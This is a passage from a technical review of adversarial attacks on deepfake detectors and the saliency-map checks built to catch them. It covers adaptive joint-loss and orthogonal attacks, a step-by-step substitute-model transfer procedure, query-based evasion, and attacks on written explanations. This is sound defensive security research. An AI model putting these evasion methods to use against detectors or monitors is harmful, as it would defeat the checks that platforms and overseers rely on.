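To find out how much the maps contribute, Pinhasov and colleagues took the trained checks and replaced every map with a black image. These are the accuracies for PGD:

| Map | EfficientNetB4ST, map / black | XceptionNet, map / black |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 99.6% / 89.2% | 90.6% / 53.1% |
| Guided backpropagation | 99.6% / 85.0% | 95.9% / 61.4% |
| Input times gradient | 97.5% / 84.6% | 86.6% / 81.8% |
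| Integrated gradients | 94.5% / 85.0% | 82.9% / 81.8% |

They conclude that the maps are pivotal. However, the checks were not trained on black maps, and a classifier can fail on unfamiliar input even if the missing part held no extra information.

Suppose a check adds one number computed from the face to another computed from the map, and flags the image if the total is above 1. Both numbers are 1 for every attacked image and 0 for every other image. The map is redundant because the first number already separates the two groups. But if a researcher blacks out the maps and the second number becomes 0 for every image, attacked images total only 1. The check then flags none of them, and its accuracy on a balanced test falls from 100% to 50%.

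A fair comparison would train a second check on faces alone, without saliency maps. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (Lapid, Dubin and Sipper, 2024), which shares two authors with the same team, came close to this by training networks to recognise attacked images without saliency maps. With PGD at the same budget of 16/255, all six networks reached an AUC of 1.00 on each of three datasets. The pictures showed objects and house numbers instead of faces, so the result doesn't carry over directly, but it suggests that PGD noise of this strength may be easy to detect from the pixels alone.

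The black-map results for EfficientNetB4ST support the same conclusion. The check still classifies 85 to 89% of images correctly without its map, so it must be getting much of its evidence from the face.

### Two attacks on the check itself

Pinhasov and colleagues then ran two adaptive attacks. In the first, the attacker has both networks and minimises

$$L_1 = \ell\big(f(x), \text{real}\big) + \ell\big(g(x), \text{unattacked}\big)$$

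where $f$ is the deepfake detector, $g$ is the check and ℓ is the usual classification loss. The check's output depends on the saliency map, so lowering the second term also adjusts the map, but only in ways that make the check accept the image.

In the second attack, the loss replaces the check with a distance between maps:

$$L_2 = \ell\big(f(x), \text{real}\big) + \lVert M(x) - M(x_0)\rVert_2$$

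Here $x_0$ is the original fake and $M$ is its saliency map. The following percentages give the share of attacked frames that the defence still detected.

| Attack | XceptionNet | EfficientNetB4ST |
|---|---|---|
| Loss includes the check, PGD | 0.00% | 0.16% |
| Loss includes the check, single step | 0.49% | 88.50% |
| Loss holds the map near the original, PGD | 0.24% | 98.60% |
| Loss holds the map near the original, single step | 0.25% | 98.30% |

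PGD with the first loss defeated both checks almost completely. The 88.5% for the single-step attack on EfficientNetB4ST is not evidence that the check is robust, because PGD with the same loss and budget found images that pass, and one large step is a poor way to search for them. Some of the 88.5% may also be frames that the detector still classified as deepfakes, since a single step had failed on 21% of frames even without the check.

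The 98.6% in the third row looks like strong resistance. But the second loss leaves out the check, so nothing in it rewards the attacker for being accepted. The check also takes the face as input, and keeping the map steady does nothing to hide noise there. The blacked-out maps suggest that the EfficientNetB4ST check relied heavily on the face, which would explain why this attack failed on it. On XceptionNet, where two of the four checks did little better than chance without their maps, the same attack succeeded. (The researchers don't say which kind of map they used in the adaptive tests, so this explanation is tentative.)

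The target is also a strange choice, because $M(x_0)$ is the map of an image that the detector correctly called fake. An attacker who matched it perfectly would present a "real" verdict with the explanation of a fake. The map of a genuine face would make a better target, since nearly all the unattacked images that reach the check are genuine faces.

The two terms can also conflict if the map has completeness. For plain gradients, the map term may give the search no useful direction unless the attacker first smooths the ReLUs. The failure of this attack is therefore weak evidence for the check, especially since an attack that did include the check exposed the check's weakness at once.

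### When a failed attack means little

Researchers who study attacks on image classifiers have met this problem before. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner broke ten published methods for detecting attacked images. They found that the obvious choice of loss function for an attack often made a defence look much stronger than it was.

One of the ten methods runs the classifier many times with random parts switched off and flags an image if the outputs vary too much. Carlini and Wagner first used a single objective to fool the classifier and keep this variation low. The defence still detected 60% of the attacked images, and would have seemed moderately successful if they had stopped there. The measure of variation used the network's probabilities, which can differ by orders of magnitude, so no fixed weight balanced the two goals. They then picked several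 fixed settings of the random parts and searched for an image that all of them misclassified in the same way. This attack fooled the defence 98% of the time.

The least effective of the ten methods used a second neural network to recognise attacks, as Pinhasov and colleagues' check does. On handwritten digits, one such network recognised 98% of attacks made without regard to it. To attack the classifier and the second network together, Carlini and Wagner merged them into one classifier with an extra label for "attacked". With two ordinary labels, as in a deepfake detector, the score for the extra label would be

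$$Z_{\text{attacked}} = (Z_D + 1)\cdot\max(Z_{\text{fake}}, Z_{\text{real}})$$

where $Z_D$ is the second network's raw score, positive if it considers the image attacked. Suppose the "real" logit is 5 and the "fake" logit is 2. If $Z_D$ is 0.4, the extra label scores 7 and wins. If $Z_D$ is −0.2, it scores 4 and "real" wins. (The construction assumes that the larger ordinary logit is positive.) The attacker can now treat the pair as one network and look for an image that it labels "real". In the 2017 tests this approach always worked, and the attacked digits differed from the originals by only about 10% more than without the second network. On small colour photographs the increase was less than 5%.

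The usual alternative is to add the two losses, as in $L_1$, but an image with a lower sum may still fail to meet both goals. Suppose the verdict changes when the first loss is below 0, and the check accepts the image when the second loss is below 0. An image with losses of +1 and −5 has a total of −4, which is lower than the −2 of an image with losses of −1 and −1, but only the latter image changes the verdict and passes the check.

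Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) call this "perturbation waste" in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* and give two remedies. The *selective* attack lowers only the verdict loss at each step where the verdict hasn't changed yet, and otherwise targets only the check, so the attacker doesn't need to set a weight between the two. But if the two gradients point in nearly opposite directions, each step undoes the previous one.

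The *orthogonal* attack avoids this by removing the part of a step that would affect the other loss. When working on the verdict, it uses

$$d = \nabla L_{\text{verdict}} - \frac{\nabla L_{\text{verdict}}\cdot\nabla L_{\text{check}}}{\lVert\nabla L_{\text{check}}\rVert^2}\;\nabla L_{\text{check}}$$

For example, let the verdict gradient be $(1, 0)$ and the check gradient $(-0.6, 0.8)$. A small step of size $s$ against the verdict gradient lowers the verdict loss by $s$ but raises the check loss by $0.6s$. The formula gives $d = (0.64, 0.48)$, which is perpendicular to the check gradient. A step of $-sd$ lowers the verdict loss by $0.64s$ and, to first order, leaves the check loss unchanged.

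Bryniarski and colleagues used the two methods on four previously unbroken detection defences. One of them used SPAM features, the pixel-pattern counts from image forensics, to detect attacks. In all four cases the protected classifier's accuracy fell to 0%, and the detector did worse than guessing. Another defence plants deliberate weaknesses in the network to lure attackers, and its developers had reported that attacks succeeded 2% of the time. The orthogonal attack succeeded every time under the same limit on changes to the image.

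These success rates assume a fixed rate of false alarms. The standard measure is the share of attacks that change the verdict and escape detection when the defender sets the threshold to flag, say, 5% of unattacked images. Carlini and Wagner point out that accuracy alone can mislead. A check with 60% accuracy might be useful, catching a fifth of all attacks with no false alarms, or it might flag most images, attacked or not. They recommend reporting at least the share of attacks caught at 1% false alarms, testing on more than handwritten digits, and publishing the code. They also advise against relying on single-step attacks, as half the rows in the table of adaptive results above do.

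### Is an attacker with this much knowledge realistic?

Pinhasov and colleagues argue that it isn't realistic to assume an attacker knows the check. In their scenario, someone uploads a video to a social media platform without knowing what software the platform runs. They recommend that operators offer the check only through an interface that gives users no access to the networks. They also stress that they did not train the check on adaptive attacks.

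Raz Lapid and Moshe Sipper worked on both 2024 studies, but in the other one they and their colleagues criticise researchers for assuming that attackers know nothing about the detector, because sophisticated real-world attackers have partial knowledge. The adaptive tests gave attackers more knowledge than that. How far an attacker with partial knowledge can get depends on transfer, which those tests did not measure.

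Lapid and colleagues' image-only networks had perfect scores on ordinary PGD, but under the orthogonal attack their average AUC fell to 0.13 on one dataset and 0.00 on the other two. To fix this, the researchers trained the networks further on new orthogonal attacks, leaving the classifier unchanged. The average AUC was then 0.98 or higher on every dataset, and at a 5% false alarm rate the attacks succeeded at most 6% of the time.

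This is the most encouraging result for a defender who wants to keep a second network, but there are reasons for caution. When Lapid and colleagues limited the attacker to changes smaller than 16/255, the success rate rose as high as 17% for some networks. Those smaller changes were also allowed under the 16/255 limit, so the attack at that limit must have missed images that would have worked.

The claim is also very large by Tramèr's standard. On small photographs (CIFAR-10), the combined system handled 92 to 94% of images correctly under attack at 16/255. If that held for every possible attack, it would imply a slow classifier about as accurate at 8/255. The best method by Boopathy and colleagues reached 29% at 8/255 in 2020. Nobody appears to have retrained Pinhasov and colleagues' check in this way, so we don't know whether a saliency map would make the retrained network any harder to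 fool.

### Similar checks for ordinary images

Researchers fed saliency maps to a second classifier before the method was used on deepfakes. In *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations with Saliency*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), a different group from the one behind ADV², combined each image with its plain gradient map as extra colour channels and trained a network on both. The network detected nearly all attacks on handwritten digits and between 84% and 94% of attacks on photographs from ten ImageNet classes.

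They had also built a simpler detector from the classifier's first-layer features. It caught 99% of ordinary attacks, but a joint attack beat it almost every time. They expected the saliency version to hold up better because an attacker would have to keep the image and its map consistent. They wrote that existing joint attacks don't apply to it directly, but they reported no attempt to adapt one. Their expectation looks doubtful because the first adaptive attack in 2024 almost always succeeded against a check that also used both the image and its map.

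**SHAP signatures.** *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning* (Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai, 2019) explains the classifier's decision in terms of internal features instead of pixels. It uses SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, which game theorists use to divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the neurons in the layer just before the output, and each neuron gets one value for every possible label. A network with 64 such neurons and ten labels therefore produces a "signature" of 640 numbers, which a small second network classifies as normal or attacked.

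In one example, an attack made the classifier label a car as a cat. The signature of the attacked picture still had two of the five rows typical of cars, along with part of a pattern typical of cats. The second network detected such mixtures with an AUC of about 0.97 on both handwritten digits and small photographs. It did about as well on attacks that were missing from its training data.

Fidel and colleagues left attacks on the check itself to future work, noting that they would not be trivial because the SHAP computation is not differentiable. This may be less of an obstacle than it sounds. If the explained output is the logit, the last layer is just a weighted sum, and the SHAP value of neuron $i$ for label $j$ has a simple form:

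$$R_{ij} = W_{ij}\,(a_i - \bar{a}_i)$$

Here $a_i$ is the neuron's output, $\bar{a}_i$ is its average over a set of reference images and $W_{ij}$ is a fixed weight. An attacker can easily differentiate this formula. An image whose 64 features match those of a genuine example also has that example's 640-number signature. StatAttack already does something similar for whole groups of images. If the explained output is a probability, the formula is more complicated, but an attacker could still estimate gradients from queries.

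**ML-LOO.** Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ML-LOO*, saw the danger of a second network. They pointed out that an attacker can fool it together with the classifier, and used simple statistics instead. Their map comes from a method called *leave-one-out*. It sets one pixel at a time to zero and records how much the probability of the predicted label falls:

$$R_i = p(x) - p(x_{(i)})$$

where $x_{(i)}$ is the image without pixel $i$. If the probability goes from 0.95 to 0.91, that pixel scores 0.04. For small photographs, the scores of attacked images were usually more spread out than those of normal ones. Yang and colleagues measured the spread by the interquartile range, which is the distance between the score that a quarter of the pixels fall below and the score that three quarters fall below.

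This works for images that have barely crossed the decision boundary but fails when the classifier is very confident in the wrong label. They therefore measured the same spread for neurons in the middle of the network and combined the results with logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. For most of the attacks they tried, the combined check detected over 95% of the attack images at a 10% false alarm rate.

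The check's performance still depended on how confident the attacker made the classifier. After training on attacks of mixed confidence, the check caught 94% of high-confidence images at a 5% false-alarm rate, but only 21% of low-confidence images made with the same method. An attacker who stopped altering the image soon after the classifier's verdict flipped would have evaded the check about four times out of five, even without knowing about it.

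A joint attack is also still possible when statistics replace the second network. The pixel scores, their spread and the logistic regression all change predictably when the image changes slightly, so an attacker could add them to the loss. The amount of computation may be a bigger obstacle. Leave-one-out runs the classifier once for every pixel it removes, or about 50,000 times for a face of 224 by 224 pixels. This is a lot of computation for the defender and even more for an attacker, who must repeat it at every step unless they approximate the map from a sample of pixels.

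### AmI and the attacker who simply tried again

The best-known failure of an explanation-based check was in face recognition, where a classifier names the person in a picture. In 2018, Guanhong Tao and three colleagues presented a method called "Attacks Meet Interpretability" (AmI). They assumed that a correct identification should depend on features people can understand, such as eyes, noses and mouths.

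To find the neurons that respond to the nose, for instance, AmI replaces the nose in a picture with other people's noses and records which neurons change. It then puts the original nose into other faces and records which neurons stay the same. Neurons that pass both tests are called "witnesses". AmI makes a second copy of the network in which the witnesses are stronger and the other neurons weaker. If the original and the copy identify the face as different people, AmI rejects the picture as attacked. Its developers reported that it caught at least 90% of images made with one of the strongest attacks of the time.

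In *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, Carlini (2019) reduced AmI's detection rate to 0%, while AmI falsely rejected 9.9% of normal pictures. His attack made no use of the defence's design. He picked a wrong identity at random, made an image that the original network assigned to it with high confidence, and checked whether the copy gave the same identity. If it didn't, he started again with another identity. The median number of attempts was 25.

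If every attempt had the same chance of passing, a median of 25 attempts would put that chance at just under 3%. AmI would then have caught about 97% of attempts without stopping any attacker. The share of attack images that a check catches is therefore a poor measure of protection if the attacker can test images privately, or upload them repeatedly without consequences. Repeated attempts may be less effective against a deepfake detector, because the attacker has only one wrong label to aim for, but they can still vary the starting noise, the confidence or the fake itself.

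*Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings* (Ma, Ye and Mehnaz, 2023) defended AmI, objecting that Carlini had judged it only on images that had already evaded detection. It also found that AmI's results depended on a setting, β, which controls how much AmI strengthens the witnesses and which the original paper never defined. With the default β of 60, AmI recognised 19% of one kind of patch attack, compared with the published 97%. A β of 8 reproduced the published figure exactly. Other attacks needed other values, from 8 to 19, to match the published results. A defender doesn't know in advance which attack is coming, so can't tune β for each one.

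With β at 5, AmI caught all four images that had got past it at the default setting, but a fuller retest showed that it caught successful attacks by rejecting almost everything. Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, ran the attack on 6,705 pictures. The network still named the right person in 5,385 of them, and AmI at this setting flagged 4,948 of those too (92%). The retest did not include an attack aimed at the new setting. Ma and Ye also found that AmI's results changed with the operating system and the software library that ran the network, and they now recommend that researchers always report false alarms.

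### Newer detectors and written explanations

More recently, *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models* (2026) confirmed that explanations of deepfake verdicts can be unstable, although it tested a narrower attack. It is about detectors of fake speech, whose saliency maps mark moments and frequencies instead of pixels. The attacks distorted and blurred these maps for both real and fake recordings without changing the verdicts, and the sound quality remained high on automatic measures. The easiest explanations to manipulate were those of AST, a transformer that divides the sound into short pieces.

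These results don't show how often an attack would evade a check, because the verdicts stayed the same. They do create a problem for any check that treats a strange map as proof that the verdict was changed. An attacker could also give genuine recordings strange maps, and the false alarms might persuade the defender to loosen the threshold or switch the check off.

An explanation can also be written text. Multimodal models, which accept images and produce language, can describe in a sentence or two why a face looks genuine or fake, and a person or a second program could look for contradictions between the description and the picture. For an attacker with the model's parameters, the text is one more output that depends on the pixels. The model generates a sentence one word at a time and assigns a probability to each word $w_t$, given the image and the words before it. The attacker can choose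 a suitable sentence, such as a remark that the lighting on both cheeks is consistent, and add this term to the loss:

$$-\sum_t \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}, x)$$

The sum falls as the chosen sentence becomes more likely. An adaptive test of a written explanation would minimise this sum together with the verdict loss, or use the second program's score instead if a program reads the explanation. The test would also have to repeat the question several times, because these models' output is often partly random, and reword it, because an image tuned to one prompt may not produce the same answer to another.

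## Attackers who can only predict the explanation

In the adaptive tests of 2024, the attacker had copies of both the deepfake detector and the check, which most forgers won't have. If operators keep the networks behind an interface, as Pinhasov and colleagues recommend, an attacker can't see the check or the saliency map it uses and has to predict them. How much protection this gives depends on how long the networks stay secret and how accurate the attacker's predictions are.

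### How long a secret check stays secret

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the equipment, so that only a short, replaceable key has to be secret. Böhme and Kirchner cite him in arguing that forensic methods cannot rely on secrecy. They give the example of a criminal trial, where an analyst's finding can help convict someone only if it withstands the scrutiny of independent experts. Those experts then know the method and might reveal it.

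An explanation-based check would require extensive disclosure. If an analyst testifies that someone altered a picture to fool the detector, an expert for the other side would want to know how often the check gives a false alarm. To find out, she would have to run it on her own pictures. If she gets the detector, the map's formula and the second classifier, she has everything the successful attackers had in 2024. A leak would affect every later case that relied on the same networks.

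A platform is in a better position because it can remove a video without explaining the decision. The 2020 query attack by Hussain's group needed an average of 985 queries per frame, each of which returned the detector's probabilities. If a platform allowed 20 uploads a day and returned only "accepted" or "rejected", one account would need seven weeks to make 985 attempts, though attackers can open more accounts. Each answer would also contain less information than a probability.

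So the courtroom argument doesn't settle the matter for platforms. But a platform can hide only its own networks, and an attacker can guess the general design, because the detector is probably a variant of a published network and only a handful of map formulas are in common use. In Kerckhoffs's terms, the trained parameters are a very long key, but an attack that transfers works without it.

### Building a substitute

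An attacker who wants to predict the map can proceed as follows:

1. Collect real and fake faces, and train or download several substitute detectors $f_1, \dots, f_K$.
2. Choose the map formula that the defender most likely uses, compute maps $M_k$ for ordinary and attacked faces, and train a substitute check $g_k$ for each detector.
3. Search for one altered face that fools all the pairs:

$$\min_x\; \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[\ell\big(f_k(x), \text{real}\big) + \lambda\,\ell\big(g_k(x, M_k(x)), \text{unattacked}\big)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x - x_0\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

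4. Upload the result and hope that it transfers.

When the attacker averages over several substitute networks, a change that exploits a quirk of one network has little effect on the terms for the others. The search therefore tends to find changes that exploit weaknesses the networks share, and the defender's network may well have the same weaknesses.

No one seems to have published a test of this whole procedure on a deepfake detector, so the evidence has to come from tests of its parts. In 2018, Barni and colleagues were cautiously optimistic about an attacker's chances of changing the verdict. Older learning methods are sensitive to differences in training data, so an attack on a home-made copy often fails against the original. They wrote that attacks on deep networks transfer in a wide variety of settings. There were already exceptions in image forensics. That same year, Gragnaniello's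 group fooled one small network with median-filtered patches, but another small network still caught nearly all of them. The results from 2025 and 2026 below are better for the attacker, though still uneven.

There is much less evidence about the map. ADV² images usually produced a normal-looking map only with the formula they were built against, even on the same network. In 2024, Boato's group found that steering one forensic tool's tamper map had little effect on another's. Together, these results suggest that an attacker who guesses the wrong formula, or whose substitute relies on different traces, will lose control of the map.

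However, a roughly correct prediction of the defender's map may be enough for the attacker. Genuine faces differ in pose, lighting and camera, so their maps differ too, and a check with few false alarms has to accept that variety.

### Two recent attacks on unseen detectors

Ho, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *MS-GAGA*, attacked two detectors built on the standard networks ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. Without an attack, both detectors caught all 1,403 fake portraits. To attack one detector, they used the other and two further networks as substitutes for it.

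MS-GAGA makes two candidate versions of each fake. For the first, it follows the average gradient of the substitutes, randomly resizing the picture at each step and smoothing the gradient so that the result doesn't depend on exact pixel positions. For the second, it multiplies each step by a substitute's plain gradient map, which concentrates the changes on the pixels that most affect that network's output. The attack fooled the ResNet-50 detector with 99.6% of the fakes and the DenseNet-121 detector with 98.8%. The better of two older attacks in the comparison reached 73.7% and 71.0%.

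The black-box detectors were not entirely "unseen", because MS-GAGA chooses between candidates partly by whether they fool these detectors. The attacker never had the detectors' gradients but did use their verdicts, which even a secretive platform reveals.

The changes were also rather large. The attacked pictures averaged 0.69 in structural similarity, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.91 for the better of the older attacks. Part of the difference probably comes from the preprocessing, which adjusts brightness and contrast and adds a soft noise texture. Ho and colleagues describe this step as key to reaching 99%. A forger may accept a portrait that looks a little flat if nobody has the original to compare it with.

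The second attack comes from ImageCLEF 2026, an evaluation campaign in which teams submitted both fake faces and detectors. Kim, Kim and Woo (2026), in *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection*, describe an entry of 1,002 generated faces. They used PGD to lower a weighted average of the "fake" logits of 12 detectors. Their perturbation budget was 2/255, an eighth of that used by Hussain's group. Each step included simulated JPEG compression, and half also included random resizing.

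| Detectors | Role in building the attack | Faces that evaded them |
|---|---|---|
| 12 detectors | Attacked directly | 83.4% to 100% |
| 5 further groups of detectors | Held back for testing transfer | 89.1% to 100% |
| The organisers' detectors | None | 90.2% |
| The participating teams' detectors | None | 57.6% |

The drop in the last row is the most useful result for a defender. Kim and colleagues attribute it to architecture. The organisers' detectors probably belonged to the same families as the 12 targets, whereas the teams' detectors could have used any architecture. The detectors held back for testing may also have been slightly less independent than the table suggests, since Kim and colleagues mention a second round of attacks that fixed failures on one of them.

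Cropping could be another reason. The team optimised the perturbation over the whole picture, and it lost much of its effect on some detectors when software cut out the face first. Within the budget of 2/255, they could not make an image that worked both with and without cropping. Pinhasov's system first crops the image to the face, as many deepfake detectors do, so an attacker would have to build that step into the substitute.

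The 57.6% may also overstate the effect of the perturbation, because the competition scored only the attacked faces, and some of them might have passed the teams' detectors without it.

Neither attack had to pass a saliency check, and adding one could only lower the success rates for these particular images. It is less clear what would happen if the attackers had included a substitute check in the objective. The ImageCLEF entry used so little of the usual budget that it would have room for a second goal, but the experiments don't show whether a saliency map controlled on 12 substitute networks would look right on a thirteenth.

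### Hiding which features the detector uses

A defender can also follow Kerckhoffs's advice more directly, by publishing the design and drawing a secret key at random. In 2018, Chen and colleagues proposed doing this with random feature selection. They computed 686 SPAM features, which count small pixel patterns, but trained the detector on only $k$ of them, chosen at random. The attacker knows all 686 features and the training data but not which features were selected, so they attack a detector that uses the full set.

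Such an attack can fail because it changes the features by the wrong amount. Suppose there are four features, and the attacker assumes that the detector adds them all up and labels a picture "manipulated" if the total is positive. A manipulated picture has the features (3, 1, 1, 1), which add up to 6. The attacker lowers each by slightly more than 1.5, giving about (1.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5), and the total drops just below zero. If the real detector adds up only the first two features, it still gets about 1 and catches the picture. Of the six possible pairs of features, a detector using any of the three that include the first feature would catch the picture, while a detector using any of the other three would miss it.

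The attack can also push a feature in the wrong direction. Suppose two features both rise when someone filters a picture, the first twice as much as the second, and the scene adds the same disturbance to both. The full detector subtracts the second feature from the first, which cancels the disturbance. To fool it, the attacker lowers the first feature and raises the second. If the real detector uses only the second feature, the attack makes the picture look more manipulated.

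Chen and colleagues tested this on 600 pictures with a local contrast adjustment or a 3-by-3 median filter, averaging over 100 random selections of features. An attack on the pixels always succeeded against the full set of features. The results against 20 random features are below, with ranges that depend on how far the attacker pushed each picture past the decision boundary.

| Manipulation | Missed without an attack | Missed under attack |
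|---|---|---|
| Contrast adjustment | 1.3% | 36% to 55% |
| Median filter | 0% | 29% to 59% |

Using fewer features reduces accuracy only slightly because the features are highly redundant. With all 686, the detector made no errors on unattacked pictures, and with 20 it still raised almost no false alarms. But an attack that works a third to half of the time is a serious problem for anyone who has to stop most forgeries. Chen and colleagues suggest that those odds may still discourage a forger who must not fail. That seems right for someone forging a court exhibit, but much less so for someone who uploads hundreds of fakes.

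The method does not apply directly to neural networks, because training determines their features and the analyst has no list to choose from. The 2026 detector that checks a network's features against secret bits is one solution. For a saliency check, the secret could be the formula for the map, or which of its cells the second classifier uses.

### Averaging over the randomness

An attacker who knows that the defender draws a key at random can draw keys too. The method, called *expectation over transformation*, is to train $N$ random versions of the detector and lower their average loss:

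$$\min_x\; \frac1N\sum_{r=1}^{N}\ell\big(f_r(x), \text{real}\big)$$

In the example with four features, the attacker would notice that half the pairs still detect the picture. Lowering each feature by slightly more than 2, instead of 1.5, makes the total negative for all six pairs. This change is about a third larger, and it works whether or not the attacker knows the defender's secret. Carlini and Wagner had used the same principle against a randomised defence in 2017.

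Chen and colleagues tested averaging over 50 and 100 random detectors, with an attacker who could change the features directly, which is easier than changing pixels. The attack improved as the number of detectors grew, but only to about the level of the simple attack on the full feature set, and on median filtering it always did worse than the simple attack. This is probably because the average of many random selections behaves much like the full set. Averaging works best when one acceptably small change defeats nearly every key, and it fails when different keys require opposite changes, as in the example with the two features.

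How often the defender draws a new key also matters. Chen's group draws the key once and assumes that the attacker can't query the detector. With enough queries, an attacker could work out which features the detector uses. A defender who draws a new key for every upload avoids this, but then the attacker can upload the same picture again. If each draw gave a picture a 36% chance of passing, it would have a 74% chance of passing at least once in three uploads.

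*Attack-Aware Deepfake Detection under Counter-Forensic Manipulations* (Fatima, Khan and Behzad, 2025) describes a newer neural-network detector that also produces a tamper map. At test time, it processes each picture three times with small random changes to the cropping, brightness curve and JPEG compression. It averages the three logits for the verdict and takes the highest value at each pixel for the tamper map.

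The detector, published in December 2025, did extremely well in its developers' own tests. They edited each test picture in six ways meant to hide forensic traces, including recompression, slight warping, and replacing the noise with new grain. The AUC was 1.0 for every kind of edit, and accuracy at the chosen threshold was always at least 99.2%, or at most two errors in 240 pictures.

None of these tests involved an adaptive attacker. Nobody computed the detector's gradient or searched for a change that would fool it. The detector had also been trained on the same six edits, learning from the most damaging of three drawn at random for each picture. In Böhme and Kirchner's terms, the tests come closer to measuring robustness than security.

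An adaptive attack may well succeed, because the random changes are mild and an attacker can differentiate through all of them, using a simulated JPEG step like the one in the ImageCLEF entry. The detector's averaging also makes its output more predictable, which helps both honest users and the attacker.

The tamper maps are hard to judge because Fatima and colleagues had no masks showing which pixels a forger had changed and trained the maps on a softened box around each face instead. A map that highlights the face matches its training target, but this is weak evidence that it can find an edit and even weaker evidence that it would reveal an attack.

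### What a published map gives away

A platform may want to show users why it flagged a picture, but doing so would give attackers the explanation maps that the gradient-free attack by Vitrack Tamam's group depends on. The maps would also show them which part of the face is worth attacking.

Gowrisankar and Thing (2023), in *An adversarial attack approach for eXplainable AI evaluation on deepfake detection models*, measured this second effect. They wanted to rank explanation methods, reasoning that a good explanation should help someone make a better fake. They paired real frames with the fakes made from them, in which the faces have nearly the same position. A map of the real frame showed which areas led the detector to classify it as real. They divided the fake into 100 segments and altered only the one that the real frame's map ranked highest, about 1% of the pixels, by at most 16/255.

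The attack used only the detector's scores, not its gradients. The table below gives the share of face swaps that two older detectors still detected.

| Map used to choose the segment | MesoNet | XceptionNet |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 95.5% | 84.0% |
| SOBOL | 5.6% | 53.1% |
| XRAI, which sums integrated gradients over regions | 5.5% | 57.1% |
| RISE | 88.1% | 58.5% |
| LIME | 71.7% | 61.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 54.1% | 32.3% |

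Every row uses the same attack on roughly the same number of pixels, so the choice of segment made a large difference, at least for MesoNet. The table has no row for a randomly chosen segment, so we can't tell how much a map improves on a guess. The RISE map for MesoNet may have been no better than a random choice.

The attack mainly requires the original video, which anyone who swaps a face into it already has. The number of queries is a bigger obstacle, since the published algorithm could take about 8,000 per picture to attack XceptionNet. The attack was also less effective on larger pictures. When XceptionNet received faces of 299 by 299 pixels instead of 256 by 256, it still recognised 64.5% of the fakes under the Grad-CAM version of the attack.

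Later work confirmed the basic effect on newer detectors. *Towards Quantitative Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods for Deepfake Detection* (2024) used maps of the fake itself, so it needed no matching real frame. Attacking the regions that LIME identified lowered the detector's accuracy the most. The 2025 attack by Tsigos's group worked similarly. Attackers can run LIME using only queries to the detector, so withholding maps gives little protection unless the operator also limits queries.

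### What recompression does to both sides

Platforms usually compress pictures again after an upload, which can destroy a carefully tuned perturbation. Attackers can prepare for this, as Hussain's group did in 2020 and the ImageCLEF entry did for JPEG at quality 80. But the entry's evasion rates are for losslessly saved files, so they don't show how many of the faces would still evade detection on a platform that compresses more heavily.

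Compression also makes the defender's evidence less reliable. After competing as attackers, Kim and colleagues looked for ways to recognise attacked pictures. Their first method cropped each picture in three ways and recorded how the scores of eight detectors changed. It separated attacked from unattacked fakes with an AUC of 0.98. But when they tried it on ordinary JPEG-compressed photographs, the scores changed in almost the same pattern as for attacked pictures. On the competition's test set, the false alarm rate was 6.7% for pictures with an estimated JPEG quality of 90 or more, and 87.2% for those below 50.

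Another method blurs the picture slightly with a 3-by-3 median filter and measures how far the detector's logit moves. The perturbation sits in the finest detail, so removing that detail should move the logit more for an attacked picture than for an unattacked one. The method worked well with only one of six detectors, EFFORT. The table gives the method's AUC for telling attacked pictures from unattacked ones.

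| Attacked pictures | Uncompressed | After JPEG at quality 80 |
|---|---|---|
| The team's own competition entry | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| Other AI-generated faces | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Face swaps | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| Transferred expressions | 0.89 | 0.72 |

At quality 70, the AUC for face swaps was 0.47, no better than guessing. Combining several filters helped a little at quality 80, but no combination recovered a usable signal at 70 or below. These figures also come from attacks that didn't take the test into account. According to the paper, someone who attacked EFFORT with the filter in mind could plausibly evade both the detector and the test.

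Saliency maps may have the same weakness, since even small random noise can change them considerably. If compression disturbs the maps of genuine faces as much as an attack does, the defender has to choose between false alarms and missed attacks. If the check were trained only on clean, uncompressed faces, this problem would not show up until the check was deployed.

Böhme and Kirchner note that a forger can use recompression itself as an attack. It takes hardly any knowledge of the detector, and it doesn't look suspicious wherever people normally compress their pictures. A forger who recompresses a file can't claim that it came straight from the camera, so a court can demand the original. A platform has to accept whatever people upload. It can run the check before compressing the file itself, but if the uploader has already saved the fake at quality 70, the platform receives a picture much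 like millions of authentic ones.
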